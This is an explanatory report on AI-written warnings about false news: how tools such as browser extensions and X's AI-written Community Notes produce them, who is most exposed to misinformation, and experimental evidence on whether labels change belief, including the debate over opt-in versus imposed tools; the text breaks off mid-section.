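# AI warnings about false news: whether they could help the people who most need them, and whether to offer or impose them

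## What are AI warnings about false news, and what is being proposed?

An AI warning is a label, note or highlight that an AI system attaches to content as someone reads it, to tell them it may be false or misleading. Such warnings already appear under posts on the social network X, and a few small browser extensions put them on news articles and videos. They are meant to flag misinformation, which is false or misleading claims presented as fact, whether or not the person spreading them knows they are false or misleading. Some researchers and developers now want to extend the warnings to most of what people read online.

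Suppose a man in his sixties is scrolling through X and sees a post claiming that the flu jab does not work because most of the older people who died of flu last winter had had it. Most of them may well have had it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 900 out of 1,000 older people are vaccinated and that the vaccine cuts the risk of death from 2% to 1%. Nine vaccinated people and two unvaccinated people would die, so more than 80% of the dead would have had the jab even though it halved the risk. A two-line box under the post, which the man can read or scroll past, points out that most older people get vaccinated and links to the death rate in each group.

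### How a tool produces a warning

Before that box can appear, software has to find a claim worth checking, look for evidence and reach a verdict. A person or a program then has to decide whether to show the reader a warning and how to word it.

*Verify as You Go* (Sallami and Aïmeur, 2026) describes the early steps in Aletheia, a browser extension the two built at the University of Montreal. The user clicks the extension's icon and enters a statement. GPT-4, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), picks out the main factual claim and turns it into a search query. In the flu post, the claim to check is that the vaccine does not work, and a system that picked out the statistic instead could find it accurate and pass the post. Aletheia then takes the top ten web results, drops any from a list of 1,044 unreliable sites, and has a language model label each remaining source as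 supporting the claim, refuting it or unrelated to it. GPT-4 then combines the labels into a verdict of real, fake or not enough information, with a confidence score from 0 to 100%. If the evidence is insufficient or the score is below 50%, the system rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. The user gets the verdict with a short explanation.

The procedure doesn't guarantee that a verdict with a confidence score of 80 is right eight times in ten. The cut-off of 50 only determines whether Aletheia searches again, and after the third round it returns its verdict even if the score is still below 50. That is tolerable when the user has asked a question, but a tool that interrupts people unasked needs a separate rule for when not to show a warning. Raising the score required for a warning reduces false positives, which are warnings on true content, but lets more falsehoods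 through.

Some systems have a rule of this kind. In *Better with Experience*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe EvoNote, which they built to write notes on health posts. It must run at least one search and open at least one page before it writes anything. It can also abstain, and is meant to do so when the evidence cannot support a reliable correction.

On X, people decide which notes are shown. Volunteers in its Community Notes programme propose short, sourced notes and rate one another's. A note is shown publicly only if contributors who normally disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025 outside developers have been able to connect AI writers to the programme, and AI-written notes are rated in the same way. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the programme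 at X's parent company, reports that their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in a four-week period in June 2026. Of the posts with a publicly shown note, 42% had only AI-written ones.

Raters seem to like these notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all marked the AI notes helpful more often on average. The difference was about ten percentage points among centrists and smaller among right-leaning raters. However, X publicly displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. Timing probably explains part of that gap, because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, and later notes get fewer ratings.

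Voting on notes takes time. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, examined about 30,800 health notes on X, nearly all from before AI writers arrived. They found a median of 10.4 hours from the post to the first note and another 7.2 hours to a verdict from the raters. The raters never reached a verdict on 87.9% of the notes. EvoNote can draft a note in under two minutes on average, which shortens the first delay but not the second. Much of the second delay comes from a shortage of attention. According to Miller and colleagues, 54% of notes without a verdict have fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively the minimum for display. The rule itself must also account for some of the missing verdicts, because if one political camp holds a false belief firmly, a note against it may never win the cross-party approval it needs.

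Crowd approval also doesn't establish that a note is accurate. Wu and colleagues had AI judges check human-written notes that the crowd had rated helpful, first for relevance and then for correctness. Only 73% passed this stricter test. They concluded that raters often mistake fluent writing for correct writing. The AI judges can also make mistakes, so the exact figure is uncertain.

### What Forethought proposes

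The fullest plan for extending this beyond X is *Design Sketches* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that works on how society might handle the arrival of advanced AI. It outlines five tools. Some would keep track records of public figures, test AI systems for bias and flattery, or trace a claim to its origin. The two covered here would show readers warnings.

"Community notes for everything" would extend X's approach across the web. When a reader comes to a questionable claim on any page, a small AI-written card would appear with context, caveats and links. The sketch keeps the condition that a large consensus of readers should find a card helpful, but a classifier (a program trained to sort cases into types) would predict that consensus, so that a card can appear before anyone has voted. Readers' actual reactions would serve as a check afterwards. This would remove most of the delay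 on X. It would also remove, at least for a card's first readers, the human review that AI drafts now go through before the public sees them.

"Rhetoric highlighting" deals with writing that misleads without stating a falsehood. The software would break a text into its explicit and implied claims, fetch the relevant passages from any work the text cites, and run classifiers for faults such as loaded language, selective quotation or misused statistics. It would estimate how serious each fault is and choose which to flag. The reader would see a subtle underline or a coloured highlight, could hover over it for a one-line explanation, and could hide whole categories of flags. The flu post is a natural candidate because its statistic may be correct but the writer draws a faulty inference from it.

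Forethought's cost estimates are rough and based on late-2025 prices. A note on a tweet-length post would cost one to ten cents, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers. Highlighting costs more. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call (tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies charge), that is 3 million tokens an hour, which would cost between one dollar and several hundred. Most people would not pay that for private use. But one set of highlights can serve everyone who reads the same page, so a shared service run by a platform or browser maker makes more economic sense than a personal assistant.

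Forethought writes in its sketches that the tools are most valuable if they reach many people, but that "most people won't care enough to proactively seek them out". One solution would be a product with the appeal of antivirus software. Another would be to build the tools into the platforms and browsers people already use. Experts could also use the tools and pass on the benefit, much as weather satellites improve the forecast for people who never look at satellite data. Forethought does not argue for compulsion, but a tool built into a browser can easily reach people who never asked for it.

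Forethought also expects most of the benefit to come from a change in what people publish, because writers have less reason to distort if they know readers will see the distortions marked. If that is right, people who never use the tool would still benefit from others using it. But the argument is weak where it matters most for this report, because a publication whose whole audience has declined the tool loses nothing when the tool marks its articles.

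A follow-up, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, warns more directly that good tools do not help "if the wrong people use them and the right people don't". Distribution was the main objection in readers' replies to *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026), a forum post that introduced the sketches. One reader wrote that browser extensions almost never spread widely, then looked up the figures and conceded that about 30% of internet users run ad blockers. Another suggested building the tools into AI assistants instead.

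### Working prototypes

Parts of the proposal already exist. *Common Notes*, a Firefox extension from Goodheart Labs updated in August 2026, shows notes on articles and YouTube videos. It also generates notes for new releases of the blogs and podcasts its community enjoys. That is a sensible way to start, but the first notes go to people who already wanted them. A similar extension, UniversalNotes, has 65 users, according to the Chrome store.

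Several university prototypes resemble rhetoric highlighting. *Skeptik* (Fan and Lei, 2025) automatically highlights sentences in news articles that may contain logical fallacies and explains each one. *FallacyCheck* (Kronhardt, Zilt and colleagues, 2025) also scans for fallacies unasked, but it attaches a question to the passage instead of a verdict, in the hope that readers will examine the argument themselves. In a first trial, 16 high-school students found it easy to use, and they generally would not have asked those questions unprompted. A study of 16 students is weak evidence of how people behave at home, and the students' opinions of the tool show little about whether their beliefs became more accurate.

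Unlike these, Trustnet contains no AI verdict. *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (Jahanbakhsh and Karger, 2024) describes how each user chooses whose judgement to trust and sees those people's accuracy ratings beside the page. Links that a trusted person has rated inaccurate appear faded, with a red cross. Thirty-two people used Trustnet for two weeks. The design respects the user's choice about as fully as a design can, but someone who trusts only people who share a false belief will see that belief marked as accurate.

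FallacyCheck and Skeptik are unusual because they act without being asked. In *The Proactive Gap*, Kronhardt, Lehnert and colleagues (2025) screened 951 records from the Chrome and Firefox stores in mid-2025 and kept 34 extensions that ran a language model on web pages or on the user's input. Not all of these were fact-checkers. The overwhelming majority of the 34 did nothing until the user started them, and Aletheia works the same way. The user must install such a tool and then doubt a particular claim enough to click. The man who finds the flu post convincing has no reason to click. Extensions also cannot work inside phone apps, and Jahanbakhsh and Karger single out WhatsApp as one where misinformation thrives.

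### Warnings and conversations

A warning comes to the reader. It is short (X caps notes at 280 characters), it concerns the item on the screen, and the reader need not do or reveal anything to receive it. A debunking dialogue asks for much more. In it, a chatbot with instructions to do so argues with evidence against a false belief that the person has stated, and answers the person's own reasons over several turns. In experiments such dialogues have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which are explanations of events as the secret work of powerful people. (Some conspiracy theories are true. The studies concern ones that the evidence contradicts.)

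Notes are easier to impose than dialogues. A platform can place a note under every copy of a post, and most people who see the post will at least glimpse the note. It can also open a chat window, but it cannot make the person state a belief and argue about it in good faith. Good results from dialogues are therefore weak evidence for compulsory warnings, and vice versa.

### Who switches the tool on

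An opt-in tool stays off until the user asks for it, as with every extension described above. A default-on tool runs unless the user switches it off, as Forethought's cards would if a browser maker shipped them as a standard feature. A mandatory tool has no off switch, because either the platform or the law requires it to run. This report counts both default-on and mandatory tools as imposed, since both reach people who did not ask for them. Mandatory tools impose much more, but a default-on tool is nearly mandatory if users can't find its off switch.

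The person who chooses a warning tool may not be the person who reads its warnings. If a daughter installs one on her father's laptop, only she has opted in. A school or an employer might also add one to every machine it manages. Platforms and states choose for far more people, and leaving a platform or a country is harder than uninstalling an extension.

Deciding whether the tool runs is also separate from deciding what is false. On X, contributors vote on each note, but the company decided that everyone would see the notes that win. Jahanbakhsh and Karger observe that in such systems the outcome applies even to users who disagree with it or with how the community reached it. In Trustnet, the user controls both decisions. A state could require warnings and leave the verdicts to independent fact-checkers, or it could write the verdicts itself, which would be far more dangerous.

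Uptake, the share of a group that installs, switches on or keeps using a tool, may be lowest among the people who most need it, because someone who is confident in a false belief sees little to fix. Imposing the tool would reach them, but it needs a justification that a voluntary tool does not. Philosophers call this practice epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with the information a person receives, without their consent, to make their beliefs more accurate. There are therefore three separate questions: whether a warning works on those who receive it, whether those who need it would receive it, and whether anyone may make them receive it. A tool that corrects every volunteer in a trial might never reach the man with the flu post, and even if it would work on him, that alone does not give anyone the right to impose it on him.

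## Who most needs warnings about false news?

People may need warnings about false news because they see a lot of it, believe it, spread it, or hold a belief that could lead to serious harm, for example by making them refuse treatment or attack someone. Any of these reasons could apply to the man reading the flu post, who may skip a jab that would have halved his risk of dying. The people who see the most false news don't always have the most at stake. A retired man who reads dubious political sites every day for entertainment, and believes little of what he reads, has much less at stake than a newly diagnosed cancer patient who sees one false claim about chemotherapy.

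Researchers know more about exposure and sharing than about belief and harm, because browsers and platforms record clicks. They mostly measure exposure by counting how often people come across anything from a list of websites or accounts that repeatedly publish falsehoods, rather than by checking individual claims. This method counts true articles on listed sites and misses false claims in respectable newspapers. The flu post would count only if its author, or a site it linked to, was on the list.

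### Who sees the most false content

The best-known figure comes from *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), which studied 16,442 accounts matched to US voter records and found that 1% of them accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. In the feeds of the other 99%, such sources supplied 1.18% of political links on average. But "exposure" means only that an account the person followed had posted the link. The median account among the heaviest consumers had almost 4,700 political links a day in its feed, far more than anyone could read, and the researchers suspected that many of the most extreme accounts were partly automated. The 1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people actually read a lot of false news.

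On Facebook the exposed group was much larger, and too large to call a fringe, though the comparison is rough because the two studies define exposure differently. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academics and Meta, used data on all active US adult users. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, summarizes the figures in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Untrustworthy sources made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but about 53 million accounts, or 23% of the total, received nearly 80% of this content. For the most exposed 2.5%, which would be nearly six million accounts, such sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

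Web-browsing records show that a shrinking share of American adults visits untrustworthy websites. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) found that 44.3% visited at least one during the 2016 campaign. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) repeated the analysis with 1,151 adults and found that 26.2% did, even though its list of sites was more than three times as long. According to *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, the share fell again in 2024, but those who still visited these sites did so more often. AI-generated sites made up a small fraction of the exposure.

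Older people and conservatives were more likely to visit untrustworthy sites in all three elections, though the gaps narrowed in 2024. In 2020, 37.4% of people aged 65 or over visited one, as did 36.2% of Trump supporters and 17.8% of Biden supporters. Visitors also tended to know more about politics than non-visitors, which doesn't fit the idea that they are naive readers who find these sites by accident. Moore and colleagues' statistical model included age, education, race, gender and politics but not trust in institutions, so it can't show whether distrust leads people to visit these sites.

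Health content follows a similar pattern. Lyons, King and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*, tracked 1,059 US adults for four weeks. Only 13% visited a low-credibility health site, and the top 10% of participants made more than three-quarters of the visits. Exposure again rose with age.

These findings each describe a particular platform at a particular time. Facebook referred 15.1% of visits to untrustworthy sites in 2016 and 5.6% in 2020. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so the 2020 figures describe a Facebook with more fact-checking than the current one. Website tracking also misses what people learn from influencers and podcasters. Harvard Health Publishing's *Many older adults get health information from self-defined experts online* covers a 2026 Pew report in which half of adults under 50 got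 health information from these sources, most of whom are not health professionals.

### Who spreads it

On Twitter, sharing was even more concentrated than exposure. In the 2016 panel, 0.1% of accounts, or about 16, did almost 80% of the sharing from fake news sources. That is too few to say much about what such people are like. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 election, a panel about 40 times as large. It found that 2,107 "supersharers", 0.3% of the panel, did 80% of the fake news sharing.

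The supersharers' average age was 58, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans. Few appeared to be bots, and they mostly shared by pressing the retweet button repeatedly. About 5% of the registered voters on Twitter followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower.

If those 2,107 people heeded a warning before retweeting, most of the fake news shared in that panel would disappear. Whether they would heed it depends on why they share, and Baribi-Bartov and colleagues don't know whether supersharing is activism, honest error or an attempt to mislead. A warning could help someone who shares falsehoods in error, but when the sharing is deliberate, the people who need the warning are the sharer's followers. Politicians also share links to untrustworthy sites. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources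 by political elites* found that such links rose from 5.9% of the links posted by Republican politicians in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1%. Politicians have staff who could check a link, so a lack of warnings is unlikely to be the main reason they share such links.

### Who believes it, and who could come to harm

Age is a good predictor of how much dubious news people see, but not of whether they believe false news. Lyons (2026), in *Misinformation and the Aging American*, reports that older Americans consume and share more low-credibility content, yet often identify falsehoods correctly in surveys. This is partly because much of what they engage with is hyperpartisan, meaning technically true but heavily slanted, according to PsyPost's *It's not digital illiteracy*. A programme that gave warning tools to pensioners because they visit the most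 dubious sites would reach many people who can already spot a false headline.

The people who see false news and the people who believe it do overlap, though. *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs* (Dahlke and Hancock, 2025) followed 1,194 adults around the 2020 election and found that those who visited untrustworthy sites were 17.3% more likely to believe that the certified winner had not won. Lyons and colleagues found that people who believe inaccurate health claims are more likely to come across low-credibility health content. In both studies, belief may have led to exposure as well as resulted from it.

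Surveys probably overcount the people who believe false claims. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a review of 180 misinformation surveys, over 90% of which had no clear "don't know" option. Someone who has never heard of a claim then has to guess, and the survey may record the guess as a false belief. A short warning can give a person who guessed wrong the fact they need, but someone who has held the belief for years may need much more.

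Serious harm is the hardest to study. Pizzagate, an online rumour that a Washington pizza shop was trafficking children, led an armed man to go there. Hardly any of the many people who heard the rumour did anything similar, so a survey of a thousand people would probably include nobody like him. Refusing treatment is more common, but none of the browsing studies above tracked whether participants did so. Nobody can reliably predict which readers will act on a false belief. It is much easier to identify the kinds of claim that would be dangerous to act on if false, such as medical advice or accusations of crime, and a tool could interrupt more readily for those.

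### Seekers and accidental readers

Some people come across false content by accident and others look for it. On search engines, people mostly find it by looking for it. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) examined roughly 14 billion pages of Bing results from 2022 and 2023. It separated searches for an unreliable site by name, such as "breitbart", from all other searches. Searches by name were under 2% of the total but produced about 82% of the visits to unreliable sites. Other searches led to an unreliable site less than 0.5% of the time.

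The people in Lyons and colleagues' study rarely reached dubious health sites through Google or Facebook. They went directly or clicked through from similar sites, according to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a research review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), adds that when the far-right network Parler went offline in 2021, overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall but moved to similar sites.

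People also come across false news by accident, especially in feeds. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* used Twitter bots that had no politics and gave each one a single account to follow at the start. For the three bots that started with Breitbart, almost 15% of the links in their timelines came from low-credibility sources. The sample is small, but it shows how one early choice can bring in a lot of material that nobody asked for. In *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (2025), poorer adults described coming across news passively while scrolling for entertainment. People who now seek out unreliable sites may also have first found them by accident. Greene and colleagues could not follow individuals over time, so they can't tell how someone who types in the name of such a site first heard of it.

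The distinction matters because warnings, when they work, do so by giving people new information. The man with the flu post may never have thought about how many older people get vaccinated, and two lines about it could change how he interprets the statistic. Someone who types in the name of an anti-vaccine site already knows that doctors disagree with it, and may be going there for that reason, so a label calling the site unreliable adds nothing. A note on a particular claim might still add something, since people can choose a source without having examined everything it publishes.

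So exposure is a rather bad measure of who would gain from a warning. The people with the highest exposure seem to be mostly seekers, who may learn the least from a warning. Accidental readers may learn more from each warning but would rarely see one. In a field experiment with site ratings, *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, researchers tracked the browsing of 968 people. More than 65% of them had not visited any unreliable news sites in the two to three weeks beforehand.

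### Is the problem overstated?

Budak and colleagues think public debate greatly exaggerates the problem, largely because people quote big numbers without a denominator. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Counting television as well, fake news sites account for about 0.1% of the American media diet. Yet Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. In Verasight's *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites* (2025), 56% of respondents thought a larger share of the public had visited such sites around the 2024 election than in 2020, but the share had fallen.

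If most of what people read is true, believing too little can be a bigger problem than believing too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone reads 1,000 stories a year, of which 20 are false, and believes half of the false ones. A tool that corrected all ten mistakes but made the reader reject an extra 2% of the 980 true stories would remove ten errors and add about 20. Moore and colleagues similarly warn that heightened talk of misinformation could erode trust in reliable news. This possible loss of trust is a serious objection to showing everyone warnings, and it could hold even if every warning were correct.

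But this count gives every error equal weight, when one false belief about insulin could do more damage than 20 wrongly doubted stories about politics. Averages also hide the people at the extremes, as Budak and colleagues themselves stress. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. Budak and colleagues urge platforms to concentrate on these heavy consumers, among whom "consumption is highest and the risk of real-world harm is greatest". They also expect more exposure outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is less research and moderation. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13% of that time went on content from outside the United States.

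An experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues complicates this reply. For three months around the 2020 election, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of their nearly 16,000 volunteers, which cut exposure to those sources in the feeds by about 70%. This had no measurable effect on belief in false claims or the ability to tell true from false, even among the heaviest consumers of such posts, though the estimates for them are less precise. Rizoiu points out in the UTS commentary that the change removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and that Meta was already suppressing falsehoods for everyone. Warnings also differ from removals because they give readers a reason to doubt a post. So the experiment is some evidence that cutting exposure does little in the short run, but very weak evidence about warnings.

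Both the low averages and the figures for heavy consumers depend on lists of sources already known for false news, but much of the harm may come from elsewhere. Rizoiu cites an estimate that, for COVID vaccine content, misleading material that fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of everything they caught. If that is even roughly right, some of the people who would gain most from a warning are ordinary readers who see a true but misleading statistic shortly before a medical decision. Counts of heavy consumers would miss them. The warning they need is also harder to write, because the statistic is correct.

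## Do warnings shown while people read change what they believe?

In experiments, people believe a false headline less, on average, when it carries a warning. Warnings from human fact-checkers have this effect, and so do warnings from AI when the AI is right, but wrong verdicts from AI change people's minds too. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who rated a few dozen headlines at most in one sitting, so it shows the effect of a warning just after someone reads it. A year of warnings may affect the man with the flu post quite differently.

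### Labels from human fact-checkers

The largest set of experiments is in Martel and Rand's *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), which combines 21 experiments on a total of 14,133 Americans. A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), describes the design. Each participant saw 12, 24 or 36 news posts, some true and some false. In ten experiments, participants rated how accurate each headline was, and in the other eleven they said how likely they were to share it. A randomly chosen group saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false posts, and the control group saw none.

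Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These are relative reductions, so most people who would have believed a false headline without a warning still believe it with one. For example, if 40% of people would believe a headline without a warning, about 29% would still believe it with one.

Martel and Rand also measured trust in fact-checkers with eight questions, such as how often professional fact-checkers can be relied on to check the news fairly. Among the most distrustful participants, warnings still cut belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. This matters for imposed tools because, in a separate study of 1,000 people, answers to the same questions predicted who would choose to see warnings. It seems that people who distrust fact-checkers tend to turn warnings down but still respond to them, though less than others do, when the warnings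 appear anyway.

They may not all have changed their minds, though. One explanation Martel and Rand offer is that sharing a post labeled "false" looks bad, whatever the sharer believes. An earlier version of the analysis, in Martel's thesis, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?* (2023), fits this explanation. In that version, distrust weakened the effect of warnings on belief but did not detectably change their effect on sharing. Other explanations are more consistent with real persuasion. Some people may think fact-checkers are biased in what they choose to check but competent at checking it, and some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly because their party's leaders do.

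Figures from real platforms are consistent with this but harder to interpret. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es, cites Meta's report that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a post decide not to when they see a fact-checker's warning. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of them would also have decided not to share if a prompt had simply asked "Are you sure?"

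Bingbing Zhang of the University of Iowa tested two kinds of Twitter label on false claims about immigration and found that neither directly affected how credible people thought the post was or whether they meant to share it. The wording may matter, since a label that only says a post is disputed gives the reader no new facts. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated the trustworthiness of fact-checks on a scale from 0 to 1. Notes that explained what was wrong with a post averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for a bare flag from experts. Trump supporters gave the notes 0.58 and Biden supporters gave them 0.68. These differences are small, and a reader can trust a note without changing what they believe.

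### An early AI fact-checker that did not help

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested whether an AI model could do fact-checkers' work. In March 2023 they gave ChatGPT 3.5 forty real headlines about US politics, half of them true, and asked it whether each was likely to be true. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two unsure. It did much worse on the true headlines, labelling three true, four false and 13 unsure. The true headlines were more recent, so the model's training data may not have covered the events they described.

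The researchers then showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw only the headlines (the control condition), some saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline (the forced condition), and some could click a button to reveal the answer (the optional condition). The main outcome was discernment, defined as the percentage of true headlines a person believed, or would share, minus the percentage of false ones.

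ChatGPT's answers did not improve discernment. Compared with the control condition, discernment in belief was 4.5 percentage points lower in the forced condition and 0.3 points lower in the optional one, and chance could easily explain both differences. For discernment in sharing, both differences were under one point.

Another group saw fact-checks written by one of the researchers, and their discernment in belief was 18 points higher than the control group's. This isn't a fair comparison between humans and AI. The researchers added the group at reviewers' request and collected its data a year later. The human checks were also all correct, and they told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy. The 18-point difference may therefore be due more to the checks being correct than to a human having written them.

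The null result for ChatGPT combines harmful and helpful effects. In the forced condition, belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points, and willingness to share them rose by 9.8. People were also 11.1 points more willing to share the three true headlines it called true. Each of these estimates rests on only two to four headlines, so other headlines might have produced different numbers. Correct "false" verdicts did not significantly reduce belief, which conflicts with Martel and Rand. But even the human checks in this experiment worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, so the conflict probably comes from the headlines or the format rather than from the use of AI.

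### The people who chose to look

In the optional condition, when ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who clicked to see its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who did not click. They were also more willing to share every kind of headline, true or false. Because people chose whether to click, the difference in belief does not by itself show that reading the fact-check made people believe the falsehood.

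However, the participants chose when to click, and those who clicked probably differed from those who didn't before they read the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people see a false headline and 40 of them believe it. Thirty of those 40 click, perhaps hoping for confirmation, but only ten of the 60 doubters do. After reading the fact-check, ten of the 30 believers change their minds. Twenty of the 40 people who clicked still believe the headline, or 50%, compared with ten of the 60 who did not click, or 17%. Clickers are 33 percentage points more likely to believe the headline, even though the fact-check reduced the number of believers from 40 to 30.

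This is self-selection, so the comparison can't support causal conclusions, as DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge. The fair comparison is between everyone who had the button and the control group, because people were assigned to those groups at random. The two groups had almost the same discernment, so the button seems to have done neither good nor harm overall.

About half of the participants opened an average of 37 answers out of 40, while the rest opened seven or eight. They were not significantly more likely to open answers about false headlines than about true ones. Apparently, these participants didn't know when they needed help, but an opt-in tool that waits for a click, like most of the browser extensions described earlier, relies on people knowing that.

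### Newer tests of AI labels

Readers seem willing to accept a short warning from an AI. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warnings attributed to different sources and found that all of them reduced trust in false posts, with AI warnings having a modestly larger effect. But a 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues found that fact-checkers' labels did more than AI labels to stop people sharing false stories. The results may differ because public opinion of AI changed between the studies, or because one measured trust and the other measured sharing.

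Several experiments have used graded labels. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception on Social Media* (2025), ChatGPT labelled headlines as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate, and participants' ratings rose and fell with the label. Their politics made some difference, but even headlines that suited their own side lost credibility sharply when ChatGPT called them inaccurate. The headlines themselves may explain part of the overall pattern, since those that ChatGPT calls accurate are probably more believable even without a label.

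Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, report data from 522 people who saw headlines with or without labels of the same four kinds. The presence of labels explained only about 0.3% of the variation in ratings. "Accurate" labels push ratings up and "inaccurate" ones push them down, so their effects mostly cancel out in an average over all the labels, and the small figure doesn't mean the labels failed. The better test is whether they move belief in the right direction for each headline.

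In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a setting more like social media. Participants judged health headlines, half of them true. Without help, people judge such headlines correctly only 50% to 60% of the time. Beside each headline, participants could see earlier participants' judgements and the opinion of someone presented as an expert. Some also saw an AI's verdict. In the first two experiments, that verdict was always correct, and it made people better at telling true headlines from false ones and less willing to share false ones. It had the largest effect when it contradicted the expert, and it influenced people more than the expert did overall. Some of this influence was indirect, because participants saw the judgements of earlier participants whom the AI had already swayed.

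In the third experiment, Lu and colleagues used one AI that was right 80% of the time and another that was right 55% of the time. People could not tell which verdicts were wrong, so the AI's mistakes misled them. This is unsurprising for claims that people can barely judge on their own, but those are also the claims for which they most need help.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) is the most relevant test with a recent model. In it, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one, and then rated the headline again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. It had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, each with its own list of news outlets, and the two versions judged 80% to 91% of headlines correctly.

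| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. If a tool called 90% of true headlines true and the rest false, the first study's figures imply that average trust in true headlines would rise by about 0.74 points (0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96). If the tool were right only half the time, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. ChatGPT 3.5 called more of its true headlines false than true, so DeVerna and colleagues' disappointing result is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about how a tool that is usually right would perform.

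DeVerna and colleagues found that uncertain verdicts raised belief in false headlines, but in He and colleagues' newer experiments, the verdict "unverifiable" lowered trust in them, by 0.49 points in the first experiment and 0.66 in the second. The newer finding rests on many more headlines, but wording could also explain the difference. In DeVerna and colleagues' study, ChatGPT 3.5 often replied that a claim was possible but that it had no information about it, and a reader could easily take that as mild support. For true headlines, "unverifiable" lowered trust in one of He and colleagues' experiments and slightly raised it in the other.

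The figures from He and colleagues probably overstate how well the chatbot would work in ordinary use. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbot had instructions to consult such sites where possible, so it could often look up the answer. It would have more trouble with a new rumour that nobody has checked. In Glauser's *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026), Martel similarly says that AI handles well-debunked myths well but breaking news badly. The participants also had to talk to the chatbot and then rate the same headline again, which may have prompted them to show that they had listened, whereas someone scrolling past a two-line label has no such prompt.

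### Do warnings make people dig in?

A warning might annoy people who already hold a belief and strengthen that belief. Some early studies of corrections seemed to find this "backfire effect", but later studies suggest it is very rare. Martel and Rand looked for it where it seemed most likely, among people who strongly distrust fact-checkers, and found that warnings still reduced belief. In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers' chatbots lowered trust in false headlines even when participants saw the chatbot as politically distant from them.

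Weaker forms of resistance are common, and liberals also hold on to false claims that suit them. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) told participants that a fall in gun ownership in Kentucky had brought violent crime to its lowest rate in 50 years. An AI fact-checker then said that gun ownership had not changed, so it could not explain the fall in crime. The false claim suits people who favour gun control, and in the first study, of 302 people, they continued to believe it more than opponents did.

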